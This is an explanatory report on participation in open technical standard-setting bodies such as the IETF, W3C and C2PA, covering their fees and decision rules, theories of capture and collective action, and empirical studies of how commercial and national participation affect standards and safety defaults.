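# Who participates in open standard-setting that shapes AI safety defaults

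## How an open standards process comes to set a safety default

A technical standard is a written set of rules that separate organisations can follow so that their products work together or reach the same level of quality. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard more loosely as "a formula that describes the best way of doing something" (quoted in Fort, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, 2024). Most standards are voluntary. They cover, for example, how a browser sets up an encrypted connection, how a camera signs a photograph and, more recently, how an AI system connects to outside tools.

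Standards set some safety defaults. A safety default is a protective setting or behaviour that applies when nobody changes anything, such as required authentication, a privacy setting or a chatbot's refusal. For example, a home Wi-Fi router comes with encryption on and a password printed underneath, and most households plug it in and never open the settings page. If the maker had shipped it with encryption off, most of those households would be running an open network, even though they could have turned encryption on.

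Open standard-setting is the writing of shared technical rules through a process that outsiders may join or comment on, however hard that is in practice. The participants are rarely representative of the people the rules will affect. Participation skew is the difference in makeup between these two groups. A committee on home routers made up entirely of manufacturers' engineers would be heavily skewed but might still write a good rule, so skew alone does not prove that a default is bad.

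These processes mostly settle ordinary matters: privacy, authentication, disclosure that a machine made or altered something, consent to the use of data, and how a model behaves in conversation. Most rules on severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, come from developers' own frameworks and from legislation. Fort found in 2024 that standards bodies had worked mainly on terminology and general AI standards, and had done little specific to frontier safety. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar split inside one company. The company's Preparedness Framework deals with risks from frontier capabilities, while its public Model Spec covers how the models should behave across a wide range of situations. The two overlap somewhat, since the Model Spec also contains hard rules against contributing to catastrophic harm.

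### Four ways to run an open process

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data online, has no members. Anyone who does some of the work belongs to the group, according to *Contributing to AI Preferences*, the newcomers' guide of an IETF working group on AI preferences. People take part as individuals, and the IETF's chair, Roman Danyliw, said at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025 that nobody gets special treatment because of their employer, as recorded in Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy* (2025). The IETF charges fees only for its three plenary meetings a year. For 2026 the IETF (2025) proposed $950 to $1,300 for a full week on site and $270 to $390 for a week online, and it waives the online fee for anyone who asks. An Indian government official objected at the forum that the fees were still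 too high for many people, but Danyliw said that almost 40% of IETF documents had at least one author who had not attended any on-site meeting in recent memory. People can therefore write standards remotely, though the figure doesn't show how many of them do so on an employer's time.

Other bodies charge organisations to join. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, is open to any entity. Under its *Process Document* (2023), each member has one representative on the Advisory Committee that reviews proposed standards. Fees vary with the organisation's revenue, type and country. The examples in W3C's *Membership Fees* for April 2026 are $1,905 a year for a small company in India, $7,900 for a US non-profit and €59,500 for a large company in France. Invited Experts can take part on behalf of interests that the membership lacks.

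The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the standard for signed records of how a media file was made, has three membership levels. The contributor level is open, general members join by application, and steering committee members join by invitation (C2PA, 2025). The coalition's charter and fee schedule come from the Joint Development Foundation, the non-profit that houses it. In the July 2025 copy, contributors paid nothing, general members paid $5,000 and steering members paid $27,000, and the two paying levels also needed a Linux Foundation membership. In the late-2026 list in C2PA's *Membership*, nearly all the steering members are companies, including Adobe, Google and OpenAI. The human rights group WITNESS is a general member.

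The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after shared specifications for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), charges the highest fees. Its *Members* page lists eight platinum memberships, none of them available, which cost $350,000 each and include a guaranteed seat on the governing board. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies join free, but without a vote or a board seat. The Linux Foundation, the parent organisation, is quoted in The Stack as leaving technical decisions to each project's maintainers and steering committees. Platinum members therefore don't buy direct control of the technical text, but they do influence the budget and which new projects the foundation accepts.

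The members of ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are national standards organisations. They have equal votes in ISO and IEC, but weighted votes in CEN and CENELEC. *How are standards drafted*, a Small Business Standards guide for smaller firms, describes how each member sends experts to a committee to present a national position, which a "mirror committee" of interested parties works out at home. A consumer group that wants to shape the work of JTC 21, the joint European committee on AI, will therefore usually start with its national body. In Germany that is DIN, where the lowest contribution level is €1,350 per person.

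Finally, a company can write the rules itself and ask for comments. Any OpenAI employee may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The public can send feedback, and OpenAI reports making many changes in response. OpenAI uses "default" to mean a starting point that a user or developer can override, as opposed to a hard rule that they cannot. This report uses "safety default" more broadly to include both, because both apply when nobody changes anything.

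| Process | Who may join | What it costs | Who writes the text | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Nothing by email; fees for plenary meetings, with online waivers | Participants | Working group chair judges rough consensus; a steering group approves publication |
| W3C | Any organisation; Invited Experts | Annual fee by revenue, type and country | Working group participants | Working group by consensus, then review by the whole membership |
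| C2PA | Contributors openly, general members by application, steering members by invitation | $0, $5,000 or $27,000 (July 2025), plus Linux Foundation dues for paying levels | Working group participants at any level | Working group, then steering committee |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Companies; approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | $5,000 to $350,000 for companies already in the Linux Foundation; free for associates | Maintainers of each project | Maintainers and steering committees on technical matters; board on budget and new projects |
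| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, which send experts | Depends on the national body | National experts in committee | National bodies, one equal vote each |
| CEN-CENELEC | National standards bodies; anyone may comment on a draft | Depends on the national body | National experts in committee | National bodies, by weighted vote |
| OpenAI | Employees; the public may comment | Nothing | Employees | Employees from several departments |

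### Presence, voice and decision

Participation can mean being present, having a voice, or deciding, and the table only partly separates these. A group is present when it can see the drafts and attend the discussion. It has a voice when the drafters have to address what it says. It decides when the text cannot go forward without its agreement, or when its vote counts towards the result.

Being present in standard-setting, influencing the text and having a vote often don't go together, so a membership list is evidence of very little beyond presence. Consumer Reports, the US consumer organisation, joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate in 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*. It is present and may well be heard, but it has no vote. A C2PA contributor can submit a complete first draft and still has no vote if the working group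 fails to agree. Somebody who fills in a feedback form on the Model Spec may change the text without being present at any discussion of it.

### From first draft to default

A proposed standard might, for example, require a voice assistant in a shared home to delete its recordings of speech once it has answered, unless the user has chosen to keep them. The steps that follow differ in detail between standards bodies, but their order is much the same.

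An engineer at a device maker proposes the rule with a particular danger in mind, such as a company that hoards recordings. Someone who works with victims of domestic abuse would think of a different danger, that the "user" who may choose to keep the recordings could be the abusive partner who owns the account. Danyliw described a similar case in work on detecting unwanted location trackers. Engineers and policymakers believed they understood the threat until specialists in intimate partner violence changed the starting point entirely. The specialists had great influence because they spoke up early, and without them the group might never have known there was anything to discuss. At W3C, an absent group can miss an even earlier choice, because members review a working group's charter before the work begins. W3C (2025) has added a formal phase for raising and tracking problems with a charter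 before that review.

Next, an editor turns the discussion into a written draft. Choices that look like routine drafting determine who gets the protection and what it covers, such as whether "user" means the account holder or anyone in the room, and whether "recordings" includes transcripts. Under C2PA's charter, once a working group adopts a draft, it becomes the basis for all later work, so a latecomer has to argue against wording that everyone else has already accepted. Outsiders may not even know about the argument, because C2PA's members need approval to disclose the discussions publicly.

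The group then has to agree, which in the IETF means reaching rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of this rule. The chair of a working group collects the objections and judges whether the group has truly considered and answered each one. Resnick advises chairs to ask "can anyone not live with this?" instead of "is everyone OK with this?", because the second question brings out mere preferences. The group must answer an objection but need not accommodate it. For example, if an objector wants the assistant to delete transcripts too, and the group examines the request and replies that people with hearing loss rely on transcripts, the chair can proceed even if the objector still protests. The objector can then appeal.

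Rough consensus under this rule depends on whether any objection remains unanswered, not on how many people are on each side. On Resnick's account, five people in favour and a hundred against might be rough consensus, and a hundred in favour and five against might not be. In principle this helps small groups, because one advocate with a sound technical point can delay a decision that a room full of company engineers supports. But an objection counts only if someone is there to make it, and the rule favours people who are able to keep arguing. Resnick warns that when people run out of energy and say "do what you want", a chair may mistake this for agreement. Resnick also thought that many IETF decisions had by then become indistinguishable from votes.

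When a standards body votes, its rules on who can vote can limit an outsider's influence. If a C2PA working group cannot reach consensus, it needs the support of three quarters of the eligible organisations, which are general or steering members that have attended at least two of the last four meetings. In CEN and CENELEC, anyone may comment on a draft, but the national members gather the comments and cast the votes, so objectors must persuade their own national member to affect the result. At W3C, an individual can instead file a formal objection to a group's decision, and if the staff cannot resolve it, the objection goes to W3C's Council.

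Some of the hardest bargaining can be over a single verb. W3C, like many other bodies, uses "must" and "should" as defined in the IETF document RFC 2119. "Must" is an absolute requirement, while "should" is a recommendation that an implementer (an organisation that builds the standard into a product) may set aside for good reason. To claim conformance, an implementer has to follow the standard's normative text; the rest is guidance. If "must delete" becomes "should delete", a manufacturer can keep every recording and still advertise a conforming product. A subtler change keeps the "must" but requires only that the assistant *offer* a setting for deletion. This requirement is still binding, but the manufacturer chooses the default. A group that reads only the published summary of a draft could easily miss either change.

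Even a firm "must" in a standard has no effect until a company implements it. Danyliw told the forum that the IETF judges its work by voluntary adoption, so large vendors make their own decision after the formal one. If the biggest makers of voice assistants build in deletion, it reaches households that have never heard of the standard. They make that decision internally, where a seat on the standards committee gives outsiders no say. The possibility that vendors will refuse probably also affects the earlier steps, because a working group finds it hard to answer the objection "we will not ship this." The gap between the written rule and the product is narrower when the same company writes and implements the rule, but it still exists. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the text.

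Law and procurement can turn the voluntary rule into an obligation. Fort notes that the criteria in a standard can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation, and a public buyer can get a similar effect by asking for conformance in a tender. JTC 21 is writing its standards so that companies that follow them can be presumed to comply with the EU AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. Publication of a European standard also obliges every member country to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, under the procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*.

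A group that missed the drafting can still lobby lawmakers over whether to cite the standard, but by then the definition of "user" is fixed. The group may have to pay to read that definition, since ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards. ISO and IEC typically revise their standards every five years, and the people revising them start from the existing text.

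## Theory and statistical tests of what an unbalanced mix does

Uneven participation changes a safety default only if the people who attend want something different from the people who stay away, attending gives them some power over the text, and the text shapes the product enough that a different rule would have produced a different default. Economists and political scientists have given reasons to expect all three conditions to hold, but there are also credible reasons to think that a lopsided committee often does no harm.

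### Why some groups pay to attend

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group of people with a common interest will often fail to act on it, even when a small group with the same total interest succeeds. He starts from the premise that a shared rule benefits everyone it covers, whether or not they helped to get it. Helping takes time or money, and Olson assumes that people and organisations help only if they gain more than they put in. A party with a large stake will therefore take part, while many parties with small stakes will each wait for someone else to do it.

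The rule that a voice assistant must delete its recordings is again the example, and the figures are invented. Sending one expert to the committee costs $125,000 a year, mostly for half of the expert's salary, with the rest for travel and fees. A manufacturer sells 20 million assistants a year and earns $1 from the recordings on each, so the rule would cost it $20 million a year. Sending the expert is worth the money if it raises the manufacturer's chance of getting its preferred wording by more than 0.625 percentage points ($125,000 divided by $20 million).

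Now suppose that the 20 million households that buy the assistants value deletion at $1 each. Their combined stake is also $20 million, but a household that raised the odds of deletion by one percentage point would gain only one cent, which is less than the time it takes to open the draft is worth. A charity could attend for them, but it could not charge them for the result, because they would get the protection whether or not they donated. If the charity's yearly income were $2 million, sending one expert to one committee would use more than 6% of it.

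The two sides have equal stakes here, so the whole difference comes from how many people share each stake. The example also suggests that lower fees do little by themselves. The IETF's fee waiver for online attendance saves at most about $1,200 a year, while most of the cost of participating is salary. The same reasoning applies among companies. A small manufacturer can leave the work to a large one and still benefit from the standard, so the biggest firms should be overrepresented even within industry.

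Olson's assumption about self-interest is too strong for charities, whose staff and donors act partly from conviction. His argument explains why few such groups attend better than it explains why any do. It also doesn't cover what happens once the meeting starts.

### How attendance could become power

According to *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010), an economic study of the IETF, consensus lets interested parties block a new standard, or at least delay it. This power favours whatever happens when nobody agrees. If assistants keep their recordings today, a manufacturer that opposes a rule requiring deletion only has to stop it once, while the rule's supporters have to get it through every stage. No IETF participant has a formal veto, since a chair can proceed over an objection that the group has answered, but delay can have much the same effect.

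Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this kind of bargaining as a war of attrition. When the parties can neither pay each other off nor compromise on substance, the side that holds out longest wins. This could help the better proposal win, since its supporters may have more reason to wait. But holding out also depends on money, and at $125,000 a year, eight more months of argument would cost the charity about $83,000. Farrell and Simcoe find that the process can work better if a neutral party is allowed to break a deadlock, even if that party doesn't know which proposal is best.

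In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a study of private international rule-making that covers ISO and IEC, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli put more weight on timing and organisation. They argue that influence depends on how well a country's standards system fits the international one. Where a single national body gathers domestic views, as in much of Europe, firms hear of proposals early and present a single position. The more fragmented American system did this less well, despite the size of the US economy. By the same logic, a consumer group that works through a national mirror committee can't act earlier or be better organised than that committee.

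A company that expects to lose in one standards body can also go to another. In a model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, which Simcoe summarises, the sponsor of a technology chooses the friendliest standards body whose approval will still persuade users. Simcoe cites a list of more than 400 bodies in 2009, but approval from a body that approves everything does little to persuade them. Still, a committee may be well balanced partly because the contested work has moved elsewhere. Companies can also bypass committees. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four routes to products that work together: negotiation in a standards body, decentralised adoption, following a leader, and using converters or several systems at once.

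### Regulatory capture

Theories of regulatory capture began with public agencies, and researchers have since extended them to private bodies that do similar work. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition requires both a bad outcome and industry influence as its cause, so a committee of company engineers that writes a good rule is not a case of capture.

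Capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones. In George Stigler's 1971 account, established firms seek strict regulation because it keeps out competitors. A large maker of voice assistants might therefore support an expensive certification scheme for deletion. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead that companies would get weak AI rules or none.

The team held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The interviewees most often named agenda-setting (15 interviews), direct advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10) as channels of industry influence. A few thought companies had more resources in standards bodies and could become overrepresented there, and one suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the work. These are informed opinions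 about what could happen, and the researchers did not pick interviewees at random or approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy. The group named 14 goals for regulation, so a definition that depends on "the public interest" is hard to apply.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted industry tactics into 27 mechanisms, one of which is standard-setting in consortia without other relevant stakeholders. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The ten most common mechanisms made up half of the instances, and none of the ten came from the category that contains standard-setting. This may mean that capture of standards bodies is uncommon, but it could equally mean that reporters seldom cover committee work.

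The counts are also uncertain, because the two annotators of each article often disagreed at first. Before discussing their differences, they had chosen identical mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their taxonomy is more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for in a case record than as evidence of how often those mechanisms occur.

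Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, make a related complaint that applies even if nobody behaves badly. They argue that governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements for AI and so rely on outside standards organisations, which leaves choices about values to people whom voters cannot hold to account. (Jack Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer.) On this view, a skewed committee is a problem even when its rule is sensible, because the wrong people chose it. This objection is about legitimacy, so evidence about outcomes can't settle it.

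### Why the skew may be harmless

Implementers need to take part in standard-setting, because a standard they reject protects nobody. Suppose a committee of privacy advocates requires assistants to delete recordings within one second, which no existing device can do reliably. Manufacturers will ignore the standard, and households will be worse off than under a ten-second rule that manufacturers follow. Some of what looks like industry weakening a standard may therefore be the removal of requirements that would have failed anyway. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two apart, because implementers often say in the same message that they can't build something and that they don't want to.

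Engineers may also act as individuals. According to Yates and Murphy, the committee system grew out of engineering societies in the late nineteenth century, and the IETF still asks participants, in its conduct guidelines, to use their best engineering judgment. In *Leaders and participation in transnational internet governance*, Winzen and Weyrauch summarise earlier research which found that IETF participants fairly uniformly oppose government use of internet infrastructure for purposes such as surveillance. On that subject, company engineers may defend users' privacy more firmly than government delegates would, in which case affiliation is a poor guide to what someone will argue for.

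Expertise is also uneven for innocent reasons. People who build browsers know the most about browsers, and most of them work for the few companies that make one. Companies also don't form a bloc. In Simcoe's model, the distortion from self-interest shrinks as the number of competing proposals grows, because each sponsor is less likely to win and so has less reason to hold out.

These points weaken the general case for worrying about skew, but they apply to some rules less than others. Manufacturers that disagree about everything else may all earn money from recordings, in which case competition between them won't help the households.

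### What each account predicts

| Situation | If skew shapes defaults | If skew is mostly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A protection would cost the attendees revenue | The draft stalls or weakens more often than one that costs them nothing | Its fate depends on technical merit and ease of deployment |
| A body needs consensus, and products have no protection yet | New protections fail far more often than harmful new rules pass | No such pattern |
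| An outside group joins before drafting starts | Its concerns reach the normative text more often than a latecomer's | A sound point succeeds at either stage |
| An engineer moves to a company with different interests | The engineer's position changes | The engineer's position stays the same |
| A body recruits many more outsiders | The text changes, or sponsors take the work elsewhere | The text changes only where the newcomers bring missing expertise |

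Under both accounts, skew should make little difference in some cases. If everyone wants the same thing, such as protection against criminals who intercept traffic, a committee of company engineers should choose roughly what users would have chosen, as long as it understands the threat. The committee's makeup also hardly matters if one company controls the product and would ignore an unwelcome standard, or if legislation has already fixed the default. A test that pools these cases with contested ones will tend to find a small average effect, even if skew matters a great deal where interests conflict.

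### Commercial participation and delay

Simcoe's 2012 study in the *American Economic Review* comes closest to a causal test. Simcoe examined whether the internet's commercialisation slowed the IETF by giving participants more to fight over. The figures here are from the 2010 manuscript.

In the model behind it, each committee member sponsors a proposal, and the proposals improve over time. The sponsor of the best one makes an offer, which may include a concession such as a cheap patent licence. The others accept a proposal of quality *x* if

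π(*x*, 0) + γ*b* ≥ β*V*

Here π(*x*, 0) is what a member gains from a standard of quality *x* when somebody else's proposal wins, and *b* is the concession. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the concession's value that reaches the recipient. *V* is the value of continuing to bargain, which β discounts because it comes later. Some delay is worthwhile because better technology may turn up. Delay becomes excessive only when winning brings private benefits and concessions are also inefficient (γ below 1). If nobody cares whose proposal wins, or the winner can fully compensate the losers, the committee stops at the right moment.

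To test this, Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe measured commercial participation by the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercial groups might also have had harder technical problems, so simply comparing them with academic groups would have been misleading. Simcoe therefore used a control group from the IETF's document series, Requests for Comments (RFCs), which includes both standards and documents published as information or experiments. The non-standards served as the control because they go through the same process, but companies have much less reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow.

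The regression had this form:

days to consensus = *a*·*S* + *b*·*C* + τ·(*S* × *C*) + controls

*S* is 1 for a standard and 0 otherwise, and *C* is the commercial share. The coefficient τ measures how much more the time to consensus rises with commercial participation for standards than for the other documents. The estimate is 7.8 days per percentage point, with a standard error of 1.9. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies about eight months of extra deliberation for a typical standard.

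The result held up when Simcoe changed the method. The estimate was 6.8 days in a sample matched on other characteristics and 5.4 days in a comparison of documents within the same working group. Using requirement words such as "must" in the first draft to predict a document's intended track gave a much less precise estimate of 12.3 days. The effect was largest for applications and transport protocols, where innovation was fastest and companies had more to lose. This fits the idea that the mix of participants matters more where interests diverge.

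Standards themselves slowed by only about 4.5 of the 7.8 days, because the control documents in the same regression got 3.3 days faster for each extra point of commercial participation. The 7.8-day figure is right if standards would also have sped up had there been nothing to fight over. Simcoe assumes they would have, which is plausible, but even the 4.5-day figure would mean more than four months of delay.

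Authors from universities and non-profits faced a further gap of about 156 days between standards and control documents. Simcoe attributes this to their having less to trade, since a professor usually can't offer a patent licence or support on another committee as a company can. This could matter for civil society, but the estimate fell to 92 days and lost statistical significance in comparisons within working groups. The non-profits were also mostly professional societies, technical consortia and research institutes, so a human rights group might do better or worse.

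The main limitation for safety defaults is that Simcoe measured how long agreement took, and a slower standard may be a better one. Earlier versions of the study found that slower standards attracted more citations, though perhaps only because they were more important to begin with. The main regressions also leave out drafts that never became RFCs, and 933 of the 2,601 drafts that went through at least one revision expired. A more elaborate model that included them found effects in the same direction. But if companies do block protections, many of the blocked proposals will be among those expired drafts, and a measure of delay can't identify them.

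### Countries, leaders and authorship

Winzen and Weyrauch looked at countries instead of companies. They coded attendance at 27 IETF meetings from 2008 to 2017 and found that the average American contingent was larger than those of the next seven countries combined. Attendance was also stable, with a country's turnout at the first meeting explaining about 90% of the variation at the other 26.

They suggest that working group chairs help to keep it that way by passing their knowledge of how the IETF works to people around them, who then attend and may later become chairs themselves. Across 124 countries, attendance rose with exports of information technology services and with the number of chairs three years earlier. Among countries already well placed to take part, those with at least five chairs tended to send 15 to 20 more people per meeting. In a model with a separate baseline for each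 country, the link with the number of chairs was no longer consistently positive. Stable differences between countries could explain much of that link, and the authors explicitly draw no strong causal conclusions. The link with exports also fits the innocent explanation that people attend from where the expertise is.

Winzen and Weyrauch then compared attendance with authorship of RFCs. Even without the United States, attendance accounted for 70% to 80% of the variation in authorship between countries. In the nine countries where attendance had changed most, authorship moved with it clearly in six, weakly in Japan, and not at all in Germany or the United Kingdom.

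A correlation between attendance and authorship is unsurprising. People who are writing an RFC have a good reason to come to the meeting and defend it, so authorship may produce attendance as much as the reverse. Authors also don't necessarily get their way on every clause. People from the same country don't necessarily share interests, and Winzen and Weyrauch assigned participants to the country of their employer's headquarters, so an engineer at Google Japan counts as American. The study is good evidence that attendance and authorship go together and change slowly, but it can't show whether German authors would choose different privacy defaults from American ones.

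### Which standards reach products

In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) studied the last step, from published text to working products. They took RFCs that other researchers had labelled as widely deployed or not, 155 of which had full data, and tested whether features of the documents, their authors and the email discussions predicted wide deployment.

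An RFC's content mattered more to its deployment than who wrote it. RFCs were better deployed when they replaced an earlier version of a protocol, added value to other protocols, or needed changes only at the two ends of a connection. Those that might need changes across the whole internet were less well deployed. This supports the view that implementers decide largely on cost and usefulness. RFCs with more requirement words per page, such as "must" and "should", were also better deployed, though the evidence was borderline. This doesn't support the idea that firm requirements deter implementers, at least for requirements that the committee has approved.

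Most author characteristics, including geographic diversity and a mix of affiliations, were not statistically significant, but the samples are far too small to show that participation makes no difference. The published coefficients also suggest that these characteristics were tested one at a time, in models with no constant term. The coefficient for having an author in Asia, which applied to 17 RFCs, is −0.8755, the natural logarithm of 5/12. Such a model would give exactly this value if 5 of the 17 were deployed and 12 were not, and the coefficients for Cisco and academic authors fit the same pattern. This tests whether the deployment rate differs from 50%, when the useful comparison is with the other RFCs.

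On this reading, wide deployment was reached by 25 of the 41 RFCs with a Cisco author (61%), 11 of the 23 with an academic author (48%) and 5 of the 17 with an author in Asia (29%), compared with about 57% of the whole sample. For academic authors, the data fit a true rate anywhere from roughly 29% to 67%, so the study could easily have missed a large effect. It also covers only published RFCs, so it can't show whether an unbalanced group dropped a protection before publication. And it measures deployment, but a widely deployed protocol can still have a poor privacy default.

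### From correlation to influence

A strong correlation between who attends and what a standard contains could arise without any influence, because a large technology industry can produce both many participants and many good proposals. A company can also influence a standard without attending. If everyone knows that the biggest manufacturer won't implement a deletion rule, a working group may drop the rule even if the manufacturer sends no one.

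A convincing test needs something that changes who attends for reasons unrelated to the standard's text. A funder could use a lottery to decide which civil society groups get money for staff and travel, then compare the drafts from the working groups that winners and losers had asked to join. Meeting locations offer a rougher test. Winzen and Weyrauch found that a country's attendance jumps when it hosts a meeting and falls back at the next one, so researchers could check whether the drafts under discussion shift as well. But a host may bring its own agenda, and people who come only because the meeting is nearby may not say much. Following engineers who change jobs would help separate the employer's interest from the engineer's own judgment, unless they moved because their views had already changed.

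The outcome measured in any of these designs should be the standard's wording. Readers who don't know who attended could compare successive drafts and record whether a protection is mandatory, whom it covers, and what happens when nobody changes a setting.

Small sample sizes are a serious obstacle. Suppose that half of contested protections become mandatory without outside participants, and 60% with them. A study would need nearly 400 contested protections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The IETF produced 309 RFCs in 2020, by McQuistin and colleagues' count, and probably few of them involved a dispute over a safety default. Detecting an increase from 50% to 80% would take only about 40 in each group, which might be feasible over several years. To study smaller differences, researchers have to follow individual disputes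 closely, tracking who raised an objection and when, what the editor changed next, and whether somebody else had already asked for the same change.

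## Counts from archives and member lists

Researchers have to measure an imbalance among participants before they can tell whether it changes a safety default. Several open bodies publish enough for outsiders to do this. The IETF keeps its mailing lists, drafts and attendance lists online, W3C publishes who belongs to each of its groups, and C2PA and the Agentic AI Foundation list the organisations that have joined. Researchers can count nearly everyone in these records, which avoids the self-selection problem of questionnaires, but working out whom each person represented is much harder.

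### How to measure concentration

Concentration is the share of all activity, such as posts, drafts or seats, that comes from the few most active people or organisations. The simplest measure is a top share, for example the percentage of all posts that come from the ten busiest organisations. Researchers also use the Gini coefficient, which takes every organisation into account. It is 0 when all of them are equally active and approaches 1 when a single one does everything. For *n* organisations in order from least to most active, where *x*ᵢ is the activity of the one in position *i*, the formula is

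G = Σ(2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ / (*n* × Σ*x*ᵢ)

Suppose five organisations send 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 people to a working group on voice assistants, 20 people in all. The numerator of the Gini coefficient is (−4 × 1) + (−2 × 1) + (0 × 2) + (2 × 4) + (4 × 12) = 50, and the denominator is 5 × 20 = 100, so the coefficient is 0.50. The largest organisation has 60% of the people.

If five charities then join with one person each, the largest organisation's share falls to 48%, but the Gini coefficient stays at exactly 0.50 because the newcomers also increase the number of organisations much smaller than the largest. A stable Gini coefficient can therefore hide a change that matters to participants. Neither measure reflects what participants want, so both would be the same whether the 12 people worked for a manufacturer or a privacy charity.

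### People and organisations at the IETF

Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Decades of IETF Affiliations*, counted 73,764 people and 6,940 organisations that took part in the IETF between 2001 and 2023. They used the records of 69 plenary meetings, about 30,400 drafts and RFCs, and 2.3 million emails from 1,100 mailing lists. Because one person can appear under several names and addresses, they first merged each person's records, as some of them had done for the 2021 study of RFC deployment. They then identified affiliations from the same sources. For instance, a draft normally names its authors' employers, and an email address at a company's domain strongly suggests that the sender works there.

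The number of organisations grew at first and then levelled off, and by some measures, such as meeting attendance and RFC authorship, it fell. The number of people and their activity also fell, despite a recent rise in some forms of engagement. Concentration among organisations stayed, in the researchers' words, "(very) roughly stable". The IETF therefore seems to have become smaller without much change in the biggest organisations' share of participation. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of a corporate takeover after 2001, though the commercialisation that Simcoe studied had largely happened by then.

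However, Zhang and colleagues could link only 30,096 of the people, or 40.8%, to an organisation. If the ten largest organisations employed 30% of the people with a known affiliation (an invented figure), their true share could be anywhere from about 12%, with nobody in the unknown group working for them, to about 71%, with everybody in it doing so. Neither extreme is likely. People who write drafts and attend meetings usually state an affiliation, so the known 40.8% probably did far more than 40.8% of the work, and many of the others may have sent a few emails and left. If so, the result is a fair guide to the IETF's most active participants but a poor guide to its least active ones, among whom volunteers and independent experts are most likely to be found.

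The gap would have little effect on the trend if it stayed constant throughout the period. But if more engineers at large companies began to post from personal addresses, the counts would increasingly understate those companies' participation, and a real rise in concentration could look like stability.

Even a stated affiliation can mislead. In *Report from the IAB Workshop on Analyzing IETF Data (AID) 2021* (RFC 9307), ten Oever, Cath and colleagues (2022) explain that participants type their affiliation into an open text field, so one company can appear under many spellings. Companies also merge, buy each other and run subsidiaries, and no authoritative list tracks these changes, so researchers compile their own by hand. Attendees at the workshop also discussed "indirect" affiliations, which researchers might trace through funding, and disagreed that diversity is a single thing to measure.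 A group might look for a mix of companies and technical backgrounds if it wants more competence, or a mix of regions if it wants its standards to be relevant worldwide.

When a small organisation merges into a large one, its people become significantly more likely to chair a working group, according to research by Justus Baron and Olia Kanevskaia that ten Oever and colleagues cite. The merger presumably didn't change the engineers' skills, so the larger employer's time, money or reputation probably helped. Chairs have power because they judge rough consensus, but the finding doesn't show that the new chairs favoured their employers.

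Doty (2021) suggested to the same workshop that people who change jobs could be another source of evidence. Zhang and colleagues found 3,658 people whose affiliation changed, about 12% of those with a known affiliation. After a change, people were briefly more active, and RFCs were more likely to reach publication but took longer. The study measured output, so it can't show whether engineers argue for different rules after changing employers.

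By the IETF's own count, people used 8,590 different email addresses in 2025 to register for a meeting, write a draft or post to a mailing list. They sent 143,903 messages and submitted 3,274 drafts. The IETF published 208 RFCs, a third fewer than the 309 that McQuistin and colleagues counted for 2020. The IETF does much of its work on mailing lists, but 4,457 individuals posted to one, so close to half of the participants apparently did not.

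The IETF's plenary meetings drew 4,662 registrations that year, 43% of them remote, and its working groups held another 258 meetings entirely online. At the end of the year 138 working groups were active, and a charity that can spare only one person could follow just a few of them. The charity might easily be counted in the annual totals without taking part in the group that was setting the default it cared about.

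### Where IETF participants come from

Silva, Silva and colleagues, in *Global Standards, Local Voices*, traced attendance at nearly every IETF meeting from the first, in 1986, to the 123rd, in July 2025. Where the lists didn't give a country, the researchers inferred it from telephone codes, email domains or the same person's entries at nearby meetings. The United States and Canada accounted for 49% of all attendances, Europe for 21% and Asia for 17%. Latin America and the Caribbean, Oceania and Africa had about 1% each, and the researchers could not place the remaining 10%. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population, so by this measure it is heavily underrepresented.

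These totals weight the early years heavily. Zhang and colleagues found a gradual shift from North American organisations towards European and Asian ones. In the IETF's 2025 community survey, 40.6% of respondents were in Europe, 35.9% in North America, 11.2% in Asia, and about 3% each in Africa and Latin America. The survey was voluntary and recorded where respondents were, not where their employers were based, so North American organisations may employ more than 35.9% of participants.

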